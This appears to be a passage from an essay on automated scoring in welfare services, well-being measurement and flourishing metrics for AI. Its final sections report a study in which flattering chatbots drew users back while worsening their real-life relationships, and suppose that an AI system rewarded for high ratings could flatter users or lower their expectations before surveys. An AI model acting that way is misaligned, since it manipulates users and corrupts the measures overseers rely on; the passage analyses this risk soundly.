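The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling in December 2023. It relied on a judgment two weeks earlier by the EU's highest court about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people have a right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. The EU court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The Austrian judges reasoned that a jobseeker's score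 would likewise count as an automated decision if it largely determined the person's group, even if an adviser made the final choice. They sent the case back so that AMS's planned use of the score could be examined more closely.

The federal court ruled for AMS again on 1 September 2025. PPC Land reports that advisers had to interview people before assessing them, and could correct the score and get an explanation of it. The software couldn't reverse their corrections, and managers could check whether advisers were accepting every score. The data protection authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). But AMS had already deleted the model and its data, at a cost of about €2.5 million, and its head said it would not bring the project back.

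The court therefore approved a set of safeguards that AMS had never used nationwide. Experience in Poland gives some reason to doubt such safeguards. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three profiles. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Poland abolished the system after its constitutional court ruled against it.

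### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme did far more harm with a much simpler calculation. From 2016, it compared people's benefit records with the tax office's record of their income. Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office often had only an annual total. When someone didn't supply their fortnightly earnings, the software divided the total evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.

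Suppose Ben earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. He then loses his job and correctly claims A$550 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging his income over the year makes it look as if he earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, he seems to have received A$425 too much in each fortnight he claimed. The government sends him a bill for A$5,525, although he owes nothing.

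The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Staff were previously expected to show that someone owed money, for instance by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old.

In November 2019, the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement in 2021, he found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people in this way and collected about A$751 million of it. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation to the refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

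In July 2023, a Royal Commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. It found that government lawyers had raised the legal problem in 2014, before the scheme began, and that the Cabinet had been misled about it.

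Robodebt involved no AI. It didn't learn from data or predict anything, and any clerk could have averaged the incomes by hand, as staff sometimes had before. People who blame "the algorithm" therefore excuse the officials who wanted the savings and ignored the warnings. Better software wouldn't have solved the problem, because even a very accurate estimate of Ben's fortnightly pay would have been a guess, and the government would still have been demanding money based on it.

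Automation did make the harm much larger. The agency went from about 20,000 of these checks a year to about 20,000 a week, far more than its staff could review. Some of them objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior officials in 2017 that the scheme was raising false debts, but they didn't stop it. Her case suggests that working with scores had not made everyone in the agency stop caring about claimants. She understood the error but had no authority to correct it.

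### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried much harder to protect people when it built Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applicants to investigate. The city wanted to find mistakes and fraud while investigating fewer people. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* described the project in 2025. The model used 15 characteristics and left out sex and nationality. The city consulted outside experts and a council that represented welfare recipients, and the council opposed the idea.

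The first version wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others. After the developers changed how much weight past cases had in the training data, this bias largely disappeared in tests. In 2023, the city ran a three-month pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others. It also led to more investigations than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding problems, so the city abandoned it.

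Some of the new bias may have been chance, because there were so few applications. The pilot nevertheless shows that a model can pass a fairness test on old cases and fail on new ones. It also shows measurement working as its defenders say it should. Amsterdam decided in advance what the model had to achieve, checked whether it did, and stopped the pilot within months, whereas Robodebt ran for more than three years.

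### A randomised trial in child protection

The best evidence in favour of scoring comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), a randomised trial with child protection workers in a Colorado county. When someone reports that a child may be in danger, a team of about five workers has a few minutes to decide whether to send an investigator. They can investigate only about three in ten reports.

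Researchers tested a tool that scored children from 1 to 20 on their risk of being placed in foster care within two years. It relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and couldn't take account of the new allegation. A child whom the authorities later removed had a higher score than one whom they didn't about 76 per cent of the time. Even a child with the top score had only a 48 per cent chance of removal.

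The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. It assigned whole households at random, so siblings were in the same group and stayed in it if they were reported again. Workers could see the score for only one group and were free to ignore it. They looked it up in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which neither the workers nor the tool's developers controlled. Hospital admissions involving an injury fell from about 17 per 100 children to 13, a drop of 21 per cent. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time. A broader index of hospital visits associated with abuse and neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance just under 5 per cent of the time. The researchers had chosen the parts of this index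 in advance, but not how to combine them. The tool had no clear effect on how often children were reported again or removed from home. The trial therefore gives moderately good evidence that the tool prevented harm, and another county ought to repeat it.

The results on inequality are less certain. The gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by between 50 and 80 per cent, but these changes could all be due to chance. Without the score, workers were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-risk Black children than other children at similar risk, but with it they investigated both groups at similar rates. However, only 170 of the children were Black, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children.

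The workers carried out about as many investigations as before, and no more of them on children with high scores, so they weren't simply obeying the score. Many of those children already had an open case or a recent investigation, so another visit might have added little. Grimon and Mills conclude from notes of team discussions that the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history and let them think about what had changed. They also estimate that the tool would have done worse alone than with the workers.

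This is close to the distinction Austria's model missed. The Colorado tool also predicted risk, not the benefit of help, but people who knew the difference decided how to respond. The researchers didn't ask families how the workers treated them, so the trial can't show whether the visits became kinder.

### What caseworkers' discretion adds

Caseworkers in homelessness services often face the same choice between helping the person in most danger and helping the person who would gain most. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) studied records from St. Louis for *Budgeting Discretion*, covering 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers placed households in either an emergency shelter or transitional housing, which was more stable but scarcer. The caseworkers used their own judgement, so the researchers reconstructed the caseworkers' usual rule from 34 facts about each household, then looked for decisions that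 departed from it.

Their model treats exceptions as a limited budget. Suppose a caseworker can make only one exception in the next two days. Tomorrow's household is equally likely to gain 6 units of welfare from it or nothing, so saving the exception is worth 3 units on average. If Cal, today's claimant, would gain 2 units, she should turn him down, but if he would gain 4, she should help him. On the last day, she should help anyone who would gain at all. So even a conscientious caseworker may give different answers to two people in the same position.

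The records partly fit this account. Caseworkers were less likely to move households down from transitional housing to a shelter when more transitional places had come free in the previous week, with a typical rise in free places going with 19 per cent lower odds of such a move. That seems sensible, since there is no point in leaving rooms empty. Other patterns are harder to defend. The odds of a departure from the usual rule were 24 per cent higher on Mondays than on other weekdays, and 24 per cent lower at weekends. Pokharel and colleagues point out that fewer staff work at weekends and that harder cases may wait until Monday. If so, the day of the week affects people's chances partly because of the staff rota, and a claimant would still have reason to resent that.

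Caseworkers can also use discretion before anyone calculates a score. Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services*, interviewed 31 staff in Toronto and observed 21 for about 60 hours. Clients often didn't want to answer intrusive questions, so workers used their judgement about how to collect the information. Clients' circumstances also changed, which makes the records a poor basis for long-range predictions. Moon and colleagues cite earlier research in which caseworkers who thought a score was too low assessed the person again to justify a better placement. The database would then show that the client met the criteria, without recording that the caseworker had made an exception. This is a form of gaming motivated by compassion, and it may help clients with sympathetic caseworkers at the expense of those without.

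### Caseworkers without a score

Many claimants have met caseworkers quite unlike the ideal that critics sometimes compare automated systems with, someone who listens carefully and knows when to bend a rule. Moon and colleagues note that homeless people often distrust services because staff have treated them with apathy and disrespect.

Experiments have found discrimination too. Johannes Hemker and Anselm Rink (2017) sent emails to German welfare offices under different names. Officials answered people with Turkish and Romanian names about as often as people with German ones, but gave them less helpful answers. Sanford Schram and colleagues (2009) asked welfare case managers in Florida whether they would cut off an imaginary client's benefits for breaking a rule. Mentioning an earlier penalty made the managers more likely to punish Black and Hispanic clients but not white ones.

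A model trained on such decisions could learn the same habits, so these studies don't show that software would be fairer. But to know whether scoring has made an office less compassionate, we have to compare how it treats people now with how it treated them before. The Colorado trial made a comparison of this kind for children's safety, but nobody has an equally good one for kindness.

### The ban on social scoring

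Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of social scoring by governments and companies. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment that is in an unrelated context, unjustified, or out of proportion to what they did. An office that cut a claimant's housing support because of unpaid library fines would probably break this rule.

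The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring still allows an agency to evaluate people for a specific lawful purpose using relevant data. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give an example of prohibited scoring in which a labour agency decides who gets support partly by using data with no apparent connection to that purpose, such as marital status. By that standard, a model like Austria's might be lawful if the agency could show that each characteristic was relevant and that the resulting treatment was justified. The Act also classes AI systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as "high-risk", which brings duties such as human oversight.

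The ban probably would not have covered Robodebt, because the Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. That exclusion may make sense in a law about AI, but claimants also need protection from simple systems that miscalculate debts. Australians eventually got that protection from ordinary welfare law, which had never allowed the government to base a debt on averaged income.

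### A right to a human decision

Some legal scholars think people should have a right to a human decision whenever the stakes are high. One reason is that a person can notice facts that no form covers, and another is that claimants may value a hearing for its own sake, as the experiments on perceived dignity suggest. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that democracy requires "role-reversible" judgement, in which those who judge could one day be judged in the same way. Software that refuses Cal's claim will never have to apply for benefits itself, as a clerk might if she lost her job.

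The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) disagrees. He points out that human decisions can be biased, careless and hard to explain, and suggests that people would often do better with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. The Colorado results don't fully support either position, because combining the workers' judgment with the score seems to have worked best.

Huq's argument is more persuasive about accuracy than about exceptions and accountability. Calibration means that a system's predicted risks match what happens on average, so a well-calibrated system can still be badly wrong about Cal if nobody recorded the fact that matters in his case. He needs a way to add that fact, which European law already partly provides. Where the GDPR allows a fully automated decision, people must generally be able to have a person intervene, give their side and contest the result.

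Poland's clerks could intervene but almost never did. An official who has ten minutes for each case and a manager who questions every correction has good reason to accept whatever the screen shows. If the right is to help Cal, the office must pay for enough staff time and let officials change the result, and it should record how often they do.

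## Surveys: whether richer and more productive countries flourish more

If pursuing output erodes things a society doesn't measure, people in rich, productive countries should fare worse on some of them. Surveys of well-being allow a rough check, but most compare countries by GDP per person, which depends on working hours as well as productivity. A country that produces $50 per hour worked, with 800 hours worked per inhabitant each year, has the same GDP per person ($40,000) as one that produces $40 per hour with 1,000 hours. The first country is more productive and its people have more free time, but comparing GDP per person misses both differences.

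### The Global Flourishing Study

*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results of a survey of 202,898 adults in 22 countries, which the polling company Gallup carried out mainly in 2023. Each country's sample is roughly representative of its adult population. The countries range from Tanzania to the United States, but none is in the World Bank's low-income group.

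The study uses VanderWeele's measure of flourishing, which averages the answers to 12 questions, two for each of its six parts, all answered on a scale from 0 to 10.

- Happiness: how satisfied people are with life, and how happy they usually feel.
- Health: how they rate their physical and mental health.
- Meaning: whether what they do is worthwhile, and whether they understand their purpose in life.
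- Character: whether they always act to promote good, and whether they can give up happiness now for more later.
- Relationships: whether they are content with their relationships, and whether these are as satisfying as they would like.
- Money: how often they worry about monthly expenses, and about safety, food or housing.

Some people see financial security as part of a good life and others as a means to one, so the researchers report results with and without the money questions. The table lists some of the scores alongside GDP per person, adjusted for local prices.

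| Country | GDP per person | Flourishing without money | Flourishing with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | $15,600 | 8.47 | 8.10 |
| Mexico | $25,600 | 8.19 | 7.64 |
| Israel | $53,400 | 8.00 | 7.87 |
| Nigeria | $6,300 | 7.82 | 7.37 |
| United States | $81,700 | 7.18 | 7.11 |
| Sweden | $70,200 | 7.04 | 7.10 |
| United Kingdom | $58,900 | 6.88 | 6.79 |
| Japan | $50,200 | 5.93 | 5.89 |

Without the money questions, the 11 richer countries in the study average 7.1 and the 11 poorer ones 7.8, and the correlation between the score and GDP per person is −0.54. Including the money questions weakens the correlation to −0.29, which could be due to chance. The published scores imply that Swedes averaged about 7.4 on the money questions and Mexicans about 4.9, so people in richer countries do tend to worry less about paying for things.

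### Satisfaction, status and meaning

The link with income depends heavily on which question people are asked. The Global Flourishing Study also asked people to imagine a ladder, from their worst possible life at the bottom to their best at the top, and say which rung they were on. The *World Happiness Report* ranks countries by this question. *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures* (Lomas, Koga and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the questions about satisfaction and happiness.

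| Question | Correlation with GDP per person | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rung of the ladder | 0.58 | 0.21 to 0.80 |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.05 | −0.38 to 0.46 |
| Usual happiness | −0.08 | −0.48 to 0.36 |

Sweden came second on the ladder but only around the middle on the other two questions. Indonesia came first on both of those and fifth on the ladder. With only 22 countries, the intervals are too wide to rule out a moderate link between income and satisfaction in either direction.

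In *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder*, Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026) cite research suggesting that the picture of a ladder itself makes people think about money and status. They found that life satisfaction was a better guide than the ladder to people's other answers in all 22 countries, and they recommend it as the best single question. Their comparison may favour satisfaction because it uses their own index, in which only two of the 12 questions are about money. But satisfaction was also the better guide to people's financial worries in 14 of the 22 countries, although they had expected the ladder to be better.

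People with fewer money worries tend to be more satisfied, even though people in the richer countries in this sample are hardly more satisfied than those in the poorer ones. This may be because people judge their finances against those of their neighbours.

The questions about meaning, relationships and character give more support to critics of a productivity-driven society. VanderWeele and his colleagues report that many rich countries score lower on these, and call the negative relationship between meaning and GDP per person "particularly striking". Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found a similar pattern in 2014, using Gallup data from 132 countries. In their analysis, differences in religiosity largely accounted for the pattern.

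Religion may matter in the newer data too. People who attended services more than once a week scored 7.67 on the full index, compared with 6.86 for those who never went. VanderWeele and colleagues think that declining religiosity may explain much of the gap between material and other kinds of well-being in rich countries. If so, people in a secular country might report less meaning however the country treated its workers. But economic growth may itself have contributed to secularisation, and one round of interviews can't separate their effects. The researchers say they aren't claiming that GDP lowers meaning.

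### Does growth make people happier?

Defenders of growth also have strong evidence. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers analysed several large international surveys in 2008 and 2013 and found that people in richer countries rate their lives more highly. They found no income at which the benefit stops. Satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income in their data, so doubling income from $5,000 to $10,000 a person raises satisfaction as much as doubling it from $40,000 to $80,000. An extra $1,000 a person therefore raises satisfaction far more in a poor country than in a rich one, where it still helps a little.

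*A Reassessment of the Relationship between GDP and Life Satisfaction* (Proto and Rustichini, 2013) adjusted for lasting differences between countries and found that life satisfaction rose clearly with income up to about $15,000 per person, then flattened.

Newer European evidence supports the case for growth. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling (2026), in *Economic development and emotional well-being*, used surveys of nearly 178,000 people in 33 countries between 2006 and 2023. A country with twice the GDP per person of another scored about 0.9 points higher on satisfaction and 0.6 points higher on emotional well-being, on scales from 0 to 10. They measured emotional well-being by asking how often in the past week people had enjoyed life or felt happy, sad or depressed.

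The same pattern appeared within countries over time. When a country's GDP per person was 10 per cent above its own average, satisfaction was about 0.12 points higher and emotional well-being 0.09 points higher. Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found income did little for people's daily moods partly because they relied on crude yes-or-no questions about the previous day. In Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom, however, well-being rose little or not at all with income, and sometimes fell.

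This evidence bears on a dispute that the economist Richard Easterlin started in 1974. He observed that decades of growth in the United States had not clearly made Americans happier, although richer people are happier than poorer people at any one time. Economists call this the Easterlin paradox. One explanation is that people compare themselves with others, so if everybody's income doubles, nobody moves ahead. Another is that they get used to what they have. They may also use the rating scale differently over time, since a woman who rates her life 7 today may imagine a much better life as a 10 than her mother did when she also answered 7 in 1975.

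Economists still disagree about the paradox. Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor examined ten European countries from the early 1980s to 2018 and found no significant link between long-run growth and happiness. Happiness depended more on how generous the welfare state was. Other researchers have found that satisfaction rises with growth over long periods in many countries. Francesco Sarracino and Stefano Bartolini found a short-run link that faded over longer periods. The evidence seems fairly strong that income and satisfaction move together over a few years, but weaker that another century of growth would make rich countries much happier.

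Part of the disagreement between the European results and the Global Flourishing Study may come from the choice of countries. European countries have relatively similar cultures and institutions, so any link between income and flourishing is easier to see. A comparison of Indonesia with Japan also reflects differences in religion, family life and how people answer survey questions.

The choice of questions also matters, because a government could get almost opposite answers about whether its people are flourishing from two reasonable indices. In *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing*, Shiba, Cowden and colleagues (2022) calculated a flourishing score from Gallup surveys of 162 countries between 2009 and 2019. New Zealand, Ireland and Australia ranked highest. In the Global Flourishing Study, Australia ranked 19th out of 22 countries when the questions about money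 were left out.

### Years of life

A survey of adults leaves out everyone who died in childhood. About one Nigerian child in ten dies before the age of five, compared with fewer than one in 400 in Japan. Life expectancy is about 54 years in Nigeria and about 84 in Japan, according to recent United Nations estimates.

Multiplying the flourishing scores without money by life expectancy gives a crude lifetime total of about 422 points for Nigeria (7.82 × 54) and about 498 for Japan (5.93 × 84). This puts Japan well ahead, although its score alone is well below Nigeria's. But the calculation treats a score of 0 as equivalent to being dead, and people may consider life bad at a somewhat higher score. If we subtract 3 points from each year's score before multiplying, Nigeria is ahead again, by 260 to 246. The surveys don't show which adjustment is right.

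Productivity helps to pay for clean water, vaccines and hospitals, so its defenders can reasonably credit it with some of the rise in life expectancy, though how much is less clear. The demographer Samuel Preston estimated in 1975 that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25 per cent of the gain in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Most of the rest came from advances such as vaccines and insecticides, which helped countries at every level of income. Developing these advances required some productivity, but poorer countries could benefit from them without first becoming rich. Among rich countries, what governments do with their money matters a great deal. Spaniards live more than five years longer than Americans with about two-thirds of the income.

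### What national averages can't show

A Swede and an Indonesian may mean different things by the same answer. One of the character questions asks how far people agree that they always act to promote good in all circumstances. A modest person, or one who takes "always" literally, will give a lower score than somebody who behaves no better. VanderWeele and his colleagues add that translation, the season and whether people answered by phone or online may affect the scores, and they warn against treating the scores as rankings.

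Answering styles probably don't fully explain the differences between countries' scores. People in Japan tend to avoid the ends of a scale, but Japan's scores were also low when the researchers reduced the answers to two categories. The *World Happiness Report* for 2018 found that immigrants were about as happy as people born in the country they had moved to, which suggests that both living conditions and upbringing affect the answers.

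Patterns between countries can also differ from patterns between people. In the Global Flourishing Study, people who find what they do worthwhile tend to be more satisfied with life (a correlation of 0.61). Yet *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, a review of earlier research, discusses a negative correlation between meaning and satisfaction across countries. A poor, religious country can have high average meaning and low average satisfaction, even if the people in it with the most meaning are also the most satisfied. So even a reliable link between high GDP and low meaning wouldn't show that a pay rise makes anyone's life less meaningful.

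Following the same people over time would help. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study has added mainland China and completed two further rounds. But only 62 per cent of the original participants took part in the second round and 54 per cent in the third, with 13 per cent in Hong Kong. The update doesn't include new national flourishing scores. A few years is also too short to see how growth changes a culture.

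A country can be rich without being optimised for output. Sweden is one of the richest countries in the study, but its laws guarantee workers at least 25 days of paid holiday a year. No surveyed country has come close to letting an AI system run its institutions to maximise productivity. The scores of rich countries therefore can't show whether such a society would be safe or harmful.

Comparisons between people in the same country avoid some of these problems and are relevant to Pope Leo's warning about enforced idleness. On average across the 22 countries, employed people scored 7.20 on the full flourishing index, compared with 6.51 for people looking for work. The gap was 1.5 points in the United States but about 0.1 in Kenya. Retired people scored 7.32, so having no job isn't always bad. Lomas and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from needing work and failing to find it.

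That might be because retired people have enough money, or because many of them chose to stop. Another possible reason is that they are no longer failing to do what others expect of them. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in 2014 that long-term unemployed people in Germany became more satisfied when they officially retired, although little else in their lives changed. This finding fits the objection about standing better than the view that everybody needs a job. A society that stopped judging people by their output might make the unemployed less unhappy, even if they remained out of work.

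### Measuring well-being and aiming at it

If output is a poor guide to how well people live, a government could measure well-being directly and try to raise that instead. The simplest method uses the WELLBY (well-being-adjusted life year), which is one point of life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. It resembles the QALY used in health care, but it can cover anything that affects how people rate their lives, including loneliness and noise.

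Suppose a council can afford one of three programmes, which cost the same.

| Programme | People affected | Gain in satisfaction for one year | WELLBYs | Extra output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshops for local firms | 30 | 0.7 | 21 | £400,000 |
| Visits to housebound people | 40 | 1.0 | 40 | None |
| A faster bus route | 5,000 | 0.01 | 50 | £100,000 |

A council that wants the most output will build the workshops, although they do least for well-being. The British Treasury's 2021 guidance suggests valuing a WELLBY at about £13,000 in 2019 prices, so the visits are worth £520,000 even though they produce nothing for sale. Counting WELLBYs has an advantage over counting output, because the council's calculations now include Cal's loneliness.

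But a council that maximises WELLBYs will choose the bus route, because gains of a hundredth of a point per passenger add up to more than the full point that visits would give each of 40 lonely, housebound people. A prioritarian could give the housebound people's gains extra weight, and any weight above 1.25 would put the visits first.

The bus figure is also nearly impossible to check. If satisfaction typically varies by about 2 points between people, a trial would need more than 600,000 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.01. So the council would have to infer the gain from other studies, and a small error would change which programme comes first. WELLBYs assume that going from 2 to 3 is worth as much as going from 7 to 8, and that a point is worth the same whoever gains it.

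### Bhutan, New Zealand and the United Nations

Bhutan's index of Gross National Happiness covers nine areas, including health, education, time use, culture and the environment, and measures whether each person has enough on each of 33 indicators. Anybody who has enough on about two-thirds of them, by weight, counts as happy. The index is the share of people who are happy, plus the share who aren't multiplied by the average proportion of indicators on which they have enough. In 2022, about 48 per cent of people counted as happy and the others had enough on about 58 per cent of the indicators on average, so the index was 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.58, or 0.78.

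Having more than enough of something doesn't raise the index, so a second car for an official in the capital can't make up for a herder's lack of a clinic. This protects people from some of the trade-offs that a simple total allows, although a government can still raise the index fastest by helping people just below a threshold.

Bhutan also shows that an index can leave people out. In the early 1990s, about 100,000 members of the Nepali-speaking minority fled or were forced out by the government, and many spent years in refugee camps. A survey of people living in Bhutan doesn't include them. A country can raise its average by making unhappy people leave, and changing the indicators doesn't correct for that unless someone also counts the people who left.

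The New Zealand Treasury's Living Standards Framework tracks areas such as health, housing, income and social connections without combining them into one number. In 2019, Jacinda Ardern's government used it in a "wellbeing budget" whose priorities included mental health, child poverty and productivity. A 2020 law required governments to set well-being objectives in their budgets.

Separate figures make it harder to hide a loss in one area behind a gain in another. They also leave ministers to decide how much a new clinic matters compared with a new road, which the weights in a single index would otherwise settle. Voters can argue with a minister about that decision, but fewer people are likely to notice an index's weights, even though they are just as political.

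In 2011, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution, sponsored by Bhutan, inviting countries to develop measures of happiness and well-being. In 2024, member states asked for an expert group to recommend a limited number of indicators to complement GDP, and in 2025 the Secretary-General appointed one led by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig. The indicators would not replace GDP, because governments still need to know how much their economies produce, if only to forecast tax revenue.

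### Flourishing metrics for AI

Ruan and colleagues want to apply the same approach to AI systems. Their Return on Flourishing ratio would compare how people fare with a system and how they would have fared without it. They would combine people's own ratings with records of behaviour and circumstances, and watch for falls in flourishing as an early sign that a system is doing harm.

They cite a study that shows why satisfaction with a product isn't enough. Researchers assigned people to more or less flattering chatbots for three weeks. Those given the more flattering ones ended up less satisfied with their face-to-face interactions and more likely to return to the chatbot. A company that measured only repeat visits would have counted this as a success, and would have had to ask about users' relationships to see the problem.

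The proposal also forbids using a gain in one area to excuse a serious loss in another. Suppose a chatbot raises people's emotional score from 6 to 8 but lowers their relationship score from 6 to 5. The average rises from 6 to 6.5, but a rule against losing more than half a point in any area would still exclude the chatbot. Somebody has to choose the areas and the size of the permitted loss, and Ruan and colleagues say these choices must be made democratically. They also say their weights haven't been tested against data or tried in the field.

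*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) explains the reasoning behind the ratio. It considers a future in which AI can do most mental work, so labour and skill are no longer scarce. Prices and GDP would then be poorer measures of how people were doing, since something immensely useful could cost almost nothing. Ruan would keep GDP and productivity as partial signals but rejects the idea that any one index could be a complete moral truth. The theory defines value as a contribution to people's lasting capability to flourish, which is closer to Sen's view than to a utilitarian total.

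### People who adapt and officials who manage the score

Sen and others have long objected that people can get used to hardship. Someone who has never been allowed to study may not miss it, and Cal may come to sincerely rate his life highly after years of being housebound. A government that maximises satisfaction would then see little to gain by helping him.

A high rating would help Cal if a hospital chose patients by QALYs, but it counts against him when a council decides who gets home visits. If he says 9 out of 10, no service can raise his score by more than 1 point, whereas someone who says 5 could gain up to 5. Ignoring his rating would be disrespectful, but relying on it alone could leave him without a ramp he would use every day.

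People often adapt only partly to hardship. In a 2007 study, the psychologist Richard Lucas found that people in Germany and Britain who became disabled grew less satisfied with their lives and recovered little over the following years. Satisfaction scores therefore reflect many hardships. To find those the scores miss, a government can also ask what people are able to do, such as leave the house, see friends or get to a doctor. This answers much of the objection, but it lets officials decide which abilities matter to people who say they are content.

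Officials can also raise a happiness index without improving anybody's life, since Goodhart's law applies to it as much as to a sales target. They can manipulate even GDP, which is based on receipts and tax records. The economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite images of lights at night and estimated in 2022 that autocracies overstate their growth by about 35 per cent.

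A questionnaire is easier to influence. Angus Deaton found in 2012 that Americans placed themselves about 0.6 rungs lower on the ladder when Gallup asked them about politics first. If a satisfaction question were equally sensitive, a city of a million adults could record 600,000 more WELLBYs a year by changing the order of its questions. At £13,000 each, these would appear to be worth £7.8 billion.

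An independent statistics office could prevent that trick by fixing the questions and publishing any changes. The office would have more trouble protecting the answers from an AI system that talks to people every day. Ruan points out that such systems can shape the wants they later satisfy, and a system rewarded for high ratings might learn to lower people's expectations or flatter them before a survey. Ruan and colleagues say their ratio isn't ready for use as an AI system's reward. A safer use would be to let independent researchers survey people who do and don't use a system, and to keep the results out of its training.
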